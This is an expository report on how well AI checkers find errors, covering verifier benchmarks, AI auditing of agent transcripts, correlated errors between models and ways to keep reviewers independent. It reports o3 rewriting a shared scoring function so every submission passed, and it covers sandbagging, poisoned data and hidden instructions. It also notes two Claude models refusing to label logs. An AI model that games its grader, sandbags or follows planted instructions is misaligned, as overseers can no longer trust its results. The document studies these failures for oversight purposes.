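A mathematician had more success with a newer model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes how he asked it to check a paper he had co-written in 2023, because he had long wondered about a calculation in the last section. The model found that the proof of Theorem 17 described certain sets incorrectly, but that the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier, which confirmed that the error was real.

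Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real, but five is a very small sample. A challenger whose flags were right only 55% of the time would still get five out of five about 5% of the time. He says he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

### What the verifier found in 1,000 AI-written papers

After building the benchmark, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran a verifier on the 1,000 papers their project had produced. According to The Economist, quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026), every paper had errors, and 842 had at least one severe error. Some of these severe errors invalidated the paper's main result.

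These are the verifier's findings, so they may include false objections. The lack of a single clean paper is therefore only weak evidence of real errors. If a verifier raised an average of three false objections per paper, distributed randomly across papers, it would object to 95% of perfect papers.

The count of severe errors is harder to attribute to false alarms. Suppose the verifier caught every paper with a severe error but also wrongly flagged 20% of the papers without one. About 803 of the 1,000 papers would then have a severe error. If it wrongly flagged half of the papers without one, the number would still be about 684.

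The Economist had the research-checking company Refine examine 100 papers that the top five economics journals accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed the papers, and a person then looked over them for serious errors. This process flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

The checks reported serious errors in 84% of the AI papers and 10% of the human-written journal papers. The gap is large enough to suggest that the AI papers were worse, but the article warns that the two checks are not directly comparable. They used different procedures and possibly different standards for a serious error. The human reviewer could also dismiss false accusations against the journal papers, which would lower their total.

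When a checker's result differs from an author's, the checker may be wrong. Cowen quotes an article's summary of a study in which Benjamin Kohler and colleagues had AI reproduce 48 social-science papers from their raw data and a description of the method. When the results differed, the error was in the AI's work about as often as in the original paper. With better models, a larger share of the discrepancies came from errors in the papers. A challenger that objected to every mismatch would therefore have been right about half the time, and more often with a better model.

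### A search for counterexamples in mathematics

In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes how he and his colleagues at MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics, had GPT-6.1 Sol check recent theorems. The model extracted the main theorems of papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work without peer review, and then looked for explicit counterexamples.

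After a verification step, the study sorted the papers into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | The search found nothing. | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge | The author's intention is clear, but the literal statement has a gap. | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor | The statement is wrong, but the repair is simple. | 30.5% | 16.1% |
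| Major | A central claim needs reworking. | 5.9% | 1.5% |

In an edge case, a theorem stated for every whole number n might fail only at n = 0, when the author plainly meant positive numbers. The objection is correct, but withdrawing the theorem would be an overreaction. Almost two-thirds of the earlier papers had a counterexample of some kind, but only about one in 17 had a major problem. Reporting only the first figure would make mathematics sound far less reliable than reporting only the second.

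Gehrunger's post doesn't say whether people or models did the verification. This matters less for a concrete counterexample, which anyone can check, than for an opinion about a proof. The severity labels require more judgement, because someone has to decide what the author meant and how much work a repair would take.

The search also misses faulty proofs of true theorems, because a true theorem has no counterexample. If Theorem 17 in Castillo-Ramirez's paper is true, as it seems to be, this kind of search would never expose the mistake in its proof. The search will also miss some false theorems because their counterexamples are too hard to find. The 35.7% of papers in which it found no counterexample may therefore still contain errors.

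The share of papers with major errors fell from 5.9% (39 of 656) to 1.5% (2 of 137). At the earlier rate, about eight of the newer papers would have had major errors, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would have been about 1%. The fall is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, because one more major error would have raised the newer rate by half.

Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation is that some authors had already checked their papers with AI and fixed the problems. Colleagues have told him they do this before posting. He also suggests that newer papers are partly AI-generated, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. More than a quarter of arXiv papers in this period acknowledged AI use.

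If authors fixed their mistakes, the papers improved, but if models overlook mistakes in AI-written arguments, the challenger's recall fell and the papers may be no better. The percentages can't distinguish between these two explanations. A good test would be to plant the same kinds of false theorem in human-written and AI-written papers and see whether the model finds fewer in the AI-written ones.

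### Auditing what agents did

When an agent reports that it has finished a task, the evidence against the claim may be buried in a transcript of millions of words. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had about 1,300 such transcripts to examine when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack involving a swarm of agents. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the evidence. METR warned that its main analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, would often uncritically side with the agent whose transcript it was reading.

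Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on an earlier METR collection called MALT, which contains logs of models working on programming and research tasks. In October 2025, human reviewers had labelled some of the logs for misbehaviour, so the researchers could compare the auditors' verdicts with those labels. They ran GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, along with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried two newer Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. The researchers had kept METR's original prompt to make the results comparable, and they suspect that both models would have labelled the logs if given a different prompt.

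One type of misbehaviour was reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a contest. It discovered that it shared a software library with the grader, and changed the scoring function so that every submission would pass. All the auditors recognised this as cheating, but the case was easy because o3 had written in its reasoning that the official scorer would now treat every submission as correct.

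The other type was sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. Researchers had typically produced these examples by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning. The examples therefore resemble planted errors and may differ from cases in which a model decides on its own to underperform.

The researchers compared the auditors at a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that each auditor wrongly flagged 5% of the acceptable transcripts. At that rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Lowering the threshold for flagging a transcript can catch more cases, but it also raises more false alarms.

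Errors in the human labels would distort these figures. If the labellers missed a subtle case of cheating and an AI auditor found it, the study would count the correct objection as a false alarm. If both missed it, the auditor's measured recall would be too high.

### Why rare errors produce so many false alarms

A false-positive rate of 5% sounds low, but it applies to everything that is in order, and usually that is nearly everything. Suppose a company audits 100,000 agent runs, of which 1% are bad. The auditor catches 98% of the bad runs, an assumed figure for a very good auditor, and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

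| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable runs | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All runs | 5,930 | 94,070 | 100,000 |

Only 980 of the 5,930 alarms are real, so the precision is about 17%. If half the runs were bad, the same auditor's precision would be 95%. With the 80% recall the auditors achieved on sandbagging, it would catch 800 of the 1,000 bad runs and still raise 4,950 false alarms.

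The general formula is:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of runs that are bad, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. When b is small, lowering f improves precision far more than raising r does. In the example, raising recall from 98% to 100% would catch 20 more bad runs. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would remove 3,960 false alarms and raise precision to about 50%.

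The auditor is still useful at 17% precision. If a person needs ten minutes to review a run, checking all 100,000 would take about 16,700 hours. Checking only the flagged runs would take about 990 hours, or 6% of the time, and would miss 20 bad runs. The danger is that someone will treat an alarm as proof that a run is bad, or stop reading alarms because five out of six are false.

A meta-verifier could shorten the list further. If it dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, 931 real alarms and 495 false ones would remain, a precision of 65%.

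Hall and Thompson concluded that the models they tested were unsuitable when catching nearly every case is very important, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. In the example, the auditor flags 5.93% of all runs. Subtracting the 5% false-positive rate and dividing by the difference between recall and that rate (93 percentage points) gives the true share of bad runs, 1%.

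This correction works only if the error rates are accurate. If the true false-positive rate were 5.5%, the same 5.93% flag rate would mean that only about 0.5% of runs were bad. Rarer behaviours require a more precise estimate of the auditor's false-positive rate.

Instructing a model to disagree can produce objections that carry no information. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for agents that draw conclusions from a database in which someone has planted false information. A devil's advocate that was not told what kind of failure to look for objected to good conclusions as often as to bad ones. When the two rates are equal, whether both are 10% or 90%, an objection gives no reason to change one's confidence in a conclusion.

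Giving agents several tools to cross-check the information worked better, because they could notice when sources contradicted each other. The rate at which they trusted the false data fell from 100% to between 0% and 25%, depending on the model.

### Why the figures do not fit on one scale

It is tempting to rank these challengers by their percentages, but each percentage answers a different question.

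| Study | Where the errors came from | What the main figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | Known errors, one per paper | Share of errors found (99%) |
| Litvak | Planted errors, ten per paper on average | Share of errors found by the best system (71%) |
| Proofs and Prompts | Authors' own errors | Share of earlier papers with a major counterexample (6%) |
| Castillo-Ramirez | Authors' own errors | Share of flagged papers with a real mistake (5 out of 5) |
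| Hall and Thompson | Misbehaviour that people had labelled | Share of sandbagging found at a 5% false-positive rate (about 80%) |

The 6% depends on both how many mathematics papers have major errors and how many of those the model can find, so it is not a measure of recall. It would be higher if more of the papers had major errors, even if the model were no better at finding them.

The same challenger can have different recall on two benchmarks because they contain different mixes of errors. Suppose a challenger finds 95% of calculation errors and 20% of omissions. Its recall is 87.5% on a benchmark with 90% calculation errors and 10% omissions, but 57.5% on one with equal numbers of each. Scores can also depend on how hard the errors are to find. McAleese and colleagues made the CriticGPT test harder by keeping only bugs that an existing critic had missed at least once.

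Precision also depends on how many errors the work contains. If the challenger with 87.5% recall raises one false objection per paper, its precision is 47% when each paper has one error and 90% when each has ten. Song's reviewers had five planted errors to find in each item, so their precision can't be compared directly with that of a challenger checking work that is nearly always right.

Results also depend on whether transcripts or objections are counted. A per-transcript false-positive rate measures how often a challenger flags an acceptable run, while per-objection precision is the share of its objections that are correct. A reviewer that raises nine false objections and one correct one about a flawed paper is right to flag the paper, but its precision is 10%.

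A fair comparison would give every challenger the same claims, use the same adjudicator, and report both the errors missed and the false objections raised. A team that wants to use a challenger would do best to test it on a random sample of the team's own claims. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If 1% of runs contain an error, people would have to examine about 10,000 runs to find 100 natural errors, and a measured recall of 80% would still be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. Planting 100 errors takes much less work, which is why so many of the available figures come from planted errors.

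## How can a challenger's independence be measured?

A challenger that finds 80% of the errors in a benchmark may find only half of those a particular generator makes, because the two tend to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) therefore defines a challenger's independence relative to a particular generator. The challenger is independent if it misses that generator's errors no more often than it misses errors from other sources. People can also lose their independence, for example by reading a model's verdict before forming their own view.

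In engineering, independence usually means separation from the developer. IEEE 1012, the standard for independent verification and validation, requires technical, managerial and financial independence. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still share blind spots because they use the same AI model. Even models from different developers usually learn from much of the same public text and code. Organisational separation therefore isn't enough to show that a challenger is independent, and someone has to measure how often it and the system it tests fail together.

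### The coincident-failure model

Ghanem's method of measurement builds on a model by Eckhardt and Lee, who studied programs that separate teams write from one specification. Take an item of work x, such as a function to write. Let b(x) be the probability that the generator makes an error on it, and t(x) the probability that the challenger misses the error if there is one. If nothing else links the two components on that item, an error occurs and escapes with probability b(x) × t(x). The average over all the items that the system handles is the escape rate:

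escape rate = E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E means the average over items. Cov, the covariance, is E[b × t] minus E[b] × E[t]. It is positive when the challenger tends to miss errors on the items where the generator tends to make them.

Suppose the generator errs on 10% of items, and the challenger misses 20% of the errors that researchers plant in items chosen at random. If the generator's errors and the challenger's misses were independent, 2% of items would contain an undetected error. If the actual figure is 5%, the covariance accounts for the other 3 percentage points. The table shows how this could happen with 1,000 items.

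| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Generator's errors | 20 (2.5%) | 80 (40%) | 100 (10%) |
| Chance that the challenger misses an error | 10% | 60% | 20% on average |
| Errors that escape | 2 | 48 | 50 (5% of items) |

Ghanem summarises the effect with a coincident-failure ratio, ρ, which is unrelated to the ρ that measures an argument's stability in the debate games.

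ρ = observed escape rate / (generator's error rate × challenger's miss rate on independently planted errors)

In the example, ρ is 5% / (10% × 20%), or 2.5. Comparing miss rates gives the same number, because the challenger misses 50% of the generator's 100 errors but only 20% of the planted ones. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates that the two components fail together more often than independent ones would. The ratio can also be below 1. Littlewood and Miller showed that two components that work by different methods can do better than independent ones, because each is strong where the other is weak.

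A challenger with a high ρ can still catch more of the generator's errors than an independent one. If it misses 2% of planted errors and has a ρ of 5, it will miss 10% of the generator's errors, while an independent challenger that misses 20% of both kinds will miss twice as many. The miss rate on the generator's own errors is therefore the better measure for choosing between challengers, and ρ is useful for judging how far a benchmark score overstates what a challenger will catch.

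The components in the table need not share any training. They fail independently within the easy items and within the hard items, so ρ is 1 in each group. It rises to 2.5 across all the items only because the hard ones are hard for both components. A common origin could raise ρ further, since a model that tends to write a faulty pattern may also tend to judge it correct. Ghanem argues that this happens when one family of models writes, defends and attacks the same software, but calls it a hypothesis because nobody had measured it directly across all three roles.

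### Programs written separately that fail together

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before language models existed. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 students at two universities, without communicating, each wrote their own version of a program that decided from radar data whether to authorise the launch of a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs and found that versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few faults, mostly in particular geometric calculations, explained most of these shared failures.

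In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages to produce 69 programs from the original specification. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 test cases to qualify, and 48 did. The researchers ran these 48 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

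Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The failures came from a few bugs that appeared in programs by different agents and in different languages. Many of these bugs traced back to ambiguous or especially difficult parts of the specification.

The researchers then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took each group's majority vote as its output. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and groups of three failed on 131. So voting cut failures by about two-thirds even though the programs were far from independent.

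Both findings hold because a vote removes any failure that only one of the three programs makes, and keeps those that two of them share. If the programs had failed independently, the 115 expected coincidences across the 1,128 possible pairs would average about 0.1 per pair. Each group contains three pairs, so its vote should have failed about 0.3 times in the million inputs instead of 131.

The failures were also concentrated in a minority of the groups. Since 11,844 groups (68%) had none, the average implies that the other 5,452 failed on about 416 inputs each, slightly more than the average single program. In those groups, two programs with the same bug outvoted the third. Adding two more programs was therefore very useful in most groups but useless in the rest, and the programs' developers and languages did not reliably predict which groups would benefit.

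A challenger can write its own version of a program and object when the two versions' outputs differ. This catches errors that only one version makes, but if both contain the same bug, their outputs agree and the challenger raises no objection.

Ron and colleagues compared the vote with the average program, which is an easier standard than the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on a multiple-choice benchmark. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, but the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. The vote was sometimes wrong on those questions because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

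### How often language models share mistakes

The simplest way to compare two models is to count how often they give the same answer, but this is a poor measure of shared errors. Two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of questions, even if they never make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer.

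One study compared the published answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on HuggingFace's. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

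Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the models. A buyer who chose one to check the other because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing.

Random choice is a low baseline, however, because exam writers often include a tempting wrong answer that many people would choose too. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the figure, since two models that both give the correct answer would then appear to share an error. These false errors make up a larger share of an accurate model's recorded errors, because it makes fewer real ones. This could explain some of the link between accuracy and shared errors, though it probably doesn't explain a pair that agrees on almost everything.

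In the same year, Goel and colleagues developed a measure that adjusts agreement for the models' accuracy and uses the probability each model assigns to each answer. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, that study also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Because the two measures differ, finding the same trend with both makes it more credible. Both studies predate the current generation of models, so neither shows how far the trend has continued.

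Shared mistakes distort the scores a model gives as an adjudicator. Suppose a judge answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, then uses its answers to mark a model that got 60 right, all of them among the judge's 80. Both are wrong on the 20 questions the judge missed. If they chose the same wrong answer on 12 of those, as the Helm average suggests, the judge marks 72 of the model's answers correct instead of 60. Kim and colleagues found that judges did overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially related models. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer to that question is wrong.

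For a panel of several judges, a useful summary is the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 for a panel of nine, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. The judges also tended to make the same kind of mistake. In 51% of their wrong answers on those items, they reported a contradiction where there was none.

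### Accepting one's own errors

These studies compare models that answer the same question. A challenger instead sees the generator's answer and has to decide whether to accept it. *Verification Mirage* tested this directly with six small open-weight models and questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions, and the researchers pooled the wrong answers. Every model then judged the whole pool in a fresh context, with no indication of which model had written each answer.

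A model could accept its own errors often because it accepts most things, or because its errors are unusually convincing to everyone. The researchers used a statistical model to separate both effects from any special tendency of a model to accept its own errors. The odds ratio for that tendency ranged from 2.32 to 8.53 across the six models, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

An odds ratio above 1 is larger than the corresponding ratio of acceptance rates. If a model accepts 50% of comparable errors by other models, an odds ratio of 2.32 means that it accepts 70% of its own, and an odds ratio of 8.53 means 90%. Those acceptance rates would give ρ values of 1.4 and 1.8, with other models' errors in place of planted ones, which is still a large effect for a challenger.

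The models may have agreed with their own wrong answers because they misread the image the same way twice. When a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. The models might instead have recognised their own style, but repeated misreading is a simpler explanation. Deliberate favouritism is unlikely, since the models weren't told whose answers they were judging.

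The models did not always depend on the image, either. When the researchers swapped it for a similar image from the same dataset, 66% of the mistaken acceptances and 70% of the correct ones stayed the same. A verdict that stays the same when the image changes can hardly be an independent check of that image, though some answers may have been true of both images.

Shared errors are particularly persistent when the verdicts guide revision. In a test with five rounds of answering and checking, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong and accepted, while only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct.

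These results may be worse than they would be on tasks without images, because checking an answer requires the model to solve the same visual problem as producing it. A challenger that can run a program or look up a source is less likely to repeat the generator's perceptual errors. The results are therefore a reason for caution about asking a model to look at an image again, but they can't be used to estimate ρ for current challengers that use tools.

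### False agreement and a check that needs no answers

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge the same claims. They call it false agreement when both models accept the same false claim. If one model accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the other accepts p₂, the rate of false agreement is:

false agreement = p₁ × p₂ + c × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

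Here c is again the correlation between the models' errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, independent errors would give 4% false agreement, where neither model flags the error. If c is 0.25, this doubles to 8%. If each model accepts only 5% of false claims, the same c raises false agreement from 0.25% to about 1.4%, which is nearly six times as high. A modest c can therefore mean a high ρ when both models are accurate, which is a reason not to compare c and ρ across studies.

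Accuracy also limits how often two models can be wrong together, because they can't agree on more false claims than the more accurate one accepts. With error rates of 10% and 5%, false agreement could be anywhere from zero to 5%, and would be 0.5% if their errors were independent. At 5%, the weaker model makes every error the better one makes, so disagreement between them never exposes a mistake by the better model.

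The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true, to see if these would reveal errors that the model's answers don't. Models' answers produced false agreement on 13.3% of false claims, and their probes did so on 9.1%.

The improvement came entirely from the probes' greater accuracy, since the correlation between the models' probes (0.28) was no lower than the correlation between their answers (0.25). Models that make the same mistake in words thus seem to represent the claim in a similarly mistaken way, and reading their internal activity does not make them independent. The formula also explains why lower correlation doesn't always help much. Pairing probes from different model families cut one measured correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell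 only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to calculate a minimum rate without knowing this. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The share of pairs on which this happens, called the consistency floor, can't exceed the true rate of false agreement.

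Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true statement. The consistency floor is then 6%, while the true rate is 10%. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. These answers are consistent, so no check for contradictions can distinguish them from correct ones.

These consistent errors are the main weakness of the method. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor captured between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in models' answers and between 5% and 77% in probes. A high floor is a clear warning, but a low one is no reassurance, because components that have learned to be consistent rarely contradict themselves and the floor can approach zero however many errors they share.

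### Nine adjudicators and a rejected paper

An adjudicator can make the same errors as the components whose dispute it is supposed to settle. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examined this by rerunning the peer review of 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025, with up to eight models from different families reviewing each paper. The experiment then followed the stages of a real conference, in which authors reply, reviewers discuss the paper, and a senior reviewer called the area chair decides. At each stage, the researchers compared what the models did with the record of what people had done.

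Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another person's did, but eight models together predicted human scores only as well as two or three people. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers, and even their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised. The models converged in the later stages but kept their shared errors. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), reading each other's reviews brought their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ones.

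In a separate experiment, nine AI systems acted as adjudicators. Newsroom America reports that, after reading reviews by other AI systems, all nine recommended accepting one paper that the conference had rejected. When they read the original human reviews of the same paper, a majority agreed with the conference.

All nine adjudicators disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of submissions after reading AI reviews, and on 5.8% after reading human reviews. If they had tossed coins, all nine would have disagreed with the conference on only about 0.2%. Their verdicts therefore depended heavily on what they had in common, which includes both their own dispositions and the reviews they read.

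The comparison between 11.2% and 5.8% is hard to interpret because the area chairs who made the real decisions had read the human reviews. AI adjudicators given those same reviews would probably have matched the conference's decisions more often even if the AI reviews had been just as good. A fairer test would give the adjudicators human reviews that the conference never saw, written by a second group of people.

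Agreement with the conference is also an imperfect measure of correctness, because area chairs make mistakes. The nine adjudicators may have been right about some of the papers they recommended accepting. The main count of missed weaknesses also doesn't credit the models for valid concerns that only they raised. The experiment is good evidence that the models make the same errors when measured against human judgments, but it can't show how many of the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

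### What the measurements need and what they miss

Calculating ρ requires one set of known errors that the generator made in its ordinary work and another that someone planted without the generator's help. The first set is harder to collect because it must include errors that the challenger missed, which people, tests or later failures have to reveal. If a team knows only about the errors its challenger caught, the challenger will appear to have missed none and ρ will be zero, which looks like ideal independence.

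The people who label errors may also share the blind spot. An error that the generator, the challenger and the labeller all overlook never enters the calculation. The same happens when the specification is wrong, because a program can perfectly meet a mistaken requirement. In both cases, the measured ρ will be too low, and finding the missing errors would require a more independent challenger.

The value of ρ can change greatly depending on which items researchers plant errors in. In the earlier table, planting errors at random gave a miss rate of 20% and a ρ of 2.5. If researchers plant errors only in easy items, the challenger misses 10% of them and ρ rises to 5. If they plant 80% of the errors in hard items, to match where the generator goes wrong, the challenger misses 50% of them and ρ falls to 1. All three figures are correct, but they serve different purposes. Planting errors at random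 measures how much the benchmark exaggerates the challenger's usefulness, while matching them to the generator's errors tests whether the generator and challenger share anything besides trouble with hard items.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) gives an example in which these two explanations are not separated. GRPO is a training method that has a model answer each question several times and compares the results. Xin studied 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems, which a simple program marked as right or wrong. The program's mistakes within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight marks carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

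One plausible reason is that answers to the same problem often take the same form, such as a fraction or a square root, and the program misreads some forms. But even if its mistakes were independent within each problem, mixing easy and hard problems would produce a correlation, as it does in the table. Xin does not claim to have separated the two effects. The example also shows that ordinary programs can have correlated errors, not just language models with a shared history.

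A reliable estimate of ρ takes many cases. If a challenger misses 50 of a generator's 100 errors and 20 of 100 planted ones, the estimate is 2.5, but the true value could plausibly be from 1.6 to 3.9. The cases must also resemble the system's intended work, because the same generator and challenger may be nearly independent on school mathematics but highly correlated on the details of a security protocol. A new version of either component requires a new measurement.

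An average can also hide a blind spot. Suppose half of a generator's errors involve units and half involve signs, and a set of planted errors has the same mix. The challenger misses 40% of the generator's unit errors and none of its sign errors, but it misses 10% of the planted unit errors and 30% of the planted sign errors. It misses 20% of each set, so ρ is 1 overall, but it is 4 for unit errors alone. In the OpenSSL case, every reviewer accepted the same mistaken assumption about padding, so a good average on other kinds of flaw would not have helped.

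The ratio doesn't identify the cause of a shared failure. Ghanem lists six things that two components may share: training data, an ancestor model, training methods and developer, tools and instructions, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Changing one of these and measuring again can show whether it matters. For example, if hiding the generator's notes from the challenger lowers ρ from 2.5 to 1.5, the notes were responsible for much of the overlap. Hiding the author's identity tests for favouritism in the same way.

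Finally, ρ covers only missed errors, and a challenger can miss fewer of them just by objecting more readily. Measuring independence therefore also requires counting the challenger's objections to correct claims from the same generator.

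## Which arrangements keep a challenger independent?

When a generator and its challenger miss the same errors, a designer can try to remove something the two share. Song distinguishes four kinds of independence, which concern the conversation behind the work, earlier rounds of review, rank and the choice of model. He treats withholding information as an option that can be combined with any of them. Ghanem's six layers add training data, tools and the standard a challenger checks against. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 adds the question of who controls and pays for the review. The table combines these lists and adds incentives.

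| What to separate | How to do it | What this protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Start a session that receives the work but not the conversation behind it. | The challenger adopts the generator's reasoning. |
| Memory of earlier rounds | Start each review without the results of previous ones. | The challenger defends its old verdicts or strains to find something new. |
| Rank | Have the challenger report to someone other than the generator. | The challenger defers to the generator. |
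| Model | Use a model with a different developer and ancestry. | Both models accept the same mistakes. |
| Information | Withhold the generator's explanation, and sometimes the original request. | The challenger examines only what someone has pointed out. |
| Tools | Give the challenger its own search results, test programs and permissions. | One faulty tool misleads both components. |
| Training data | Use a model trained on different data, or a program that doesn't learn from data. | Both components share a misconception, or believe false information that someone planted. |
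| Incentives | Reward verdicts that evidence supports, not approvals or objections as such. | The challenger colludes with the generator or objects to everything. |
| Ownership | Let someone other than the developer control the scope, budget and publication. | The developer steers the review away from awkward questions. |

A system can apply one of these arrangements strictly and neglect another. Agarwal's procedure gives its opposing agents a fresh context and uses a critic from another developer, but one person chose the targets, wrote the rules and could overrule the verdicts.

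### Separate organisations, shared models

IEEE 1012 describes three forms of independence. Technical independence means that the checkers form their own understanding of the product and did not build it. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to examine and how, and can report problems without the developer's permission. Financial independence means that the developer can't weaken the review by cutting its budget.

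These conditions protect people from loyalty and pressure. Ghanem's layers concern what two AI models have in common, and each can cause a different kind of shared failure:

- Models with the same training data learn the same idea of what normal code looks like. If an attacker plants bad examples in that data, both models learn from them.
- Models with a common ancestor tend to make similar errors, and an input designed to deceive one may also deceive the other.
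- Models with the same training methods and developer may favour each other's output.
- Components with the same tools and instructions can both fall for a malicious instruction hidden in a document that they both read.
- Components with the same method of checking have the same limits. Two language models both rely on learned expectations, for example, while a program that detects invalid memory access does not.
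- Components that check against the same standard will all accept work that faithfully follows a mistaken specification.

A challenger from another developer is trained with different methods but may still share some ancestry with the system it tests, because both companies may have built on the same open-weight model or trained on the same larger model's answers. Ghanem therefore proposes testing the layers directly. For example, a team could plant a harmless instruction in a shared source and check whether both components follow it.

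### Does a different model help?

Song compared ten ways of checking the same work, using the 900 reviews whose records he audited. The work was 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for reviewers that had not seen the original conversation.

| Reviewer | Saw the work and the original request | Saw only the work |
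|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the generator | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model | 24.0% | 27.0% |

Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the original conversation, and it did not do significantly better in a new session. No reviewer, including GPT-5.4, did significantly better than Claude did in a new session. Only a second review by Claude in the same conversation did significantly worse.

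Pairs of reviews gave a clearer result. When reviewers saw only the work, in fresh sessions, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Two Claude sessions shared 52% of their findings on average, compared with 37% to 46% for a Claude session and one by another model.

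However, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself, as many as the two Claude reviews together. The mixed pair may therefore have done better because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model from the generator. A comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews supports this explanation. On the 29 pieces of work with complete records, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

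Researchers could separate the two explanations by also having GPT-5.4 write the work. If GPT-5.4 is simply the better reviewer, two reviews by GPT-5.4 should still beat two by Claude. If it matters more that the reviewer differs from the generator, Claude's two reviews should do better. Song recommends an experiment that varies the generator and the reviewer separately, but has not run one.

The results for the weaker outside reviewers show that a model can be independent of the generator and still know too little to find its errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the original conversation. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the pair of Claude and GPT-5.4 raised the number of errors found from 85 to only 87.

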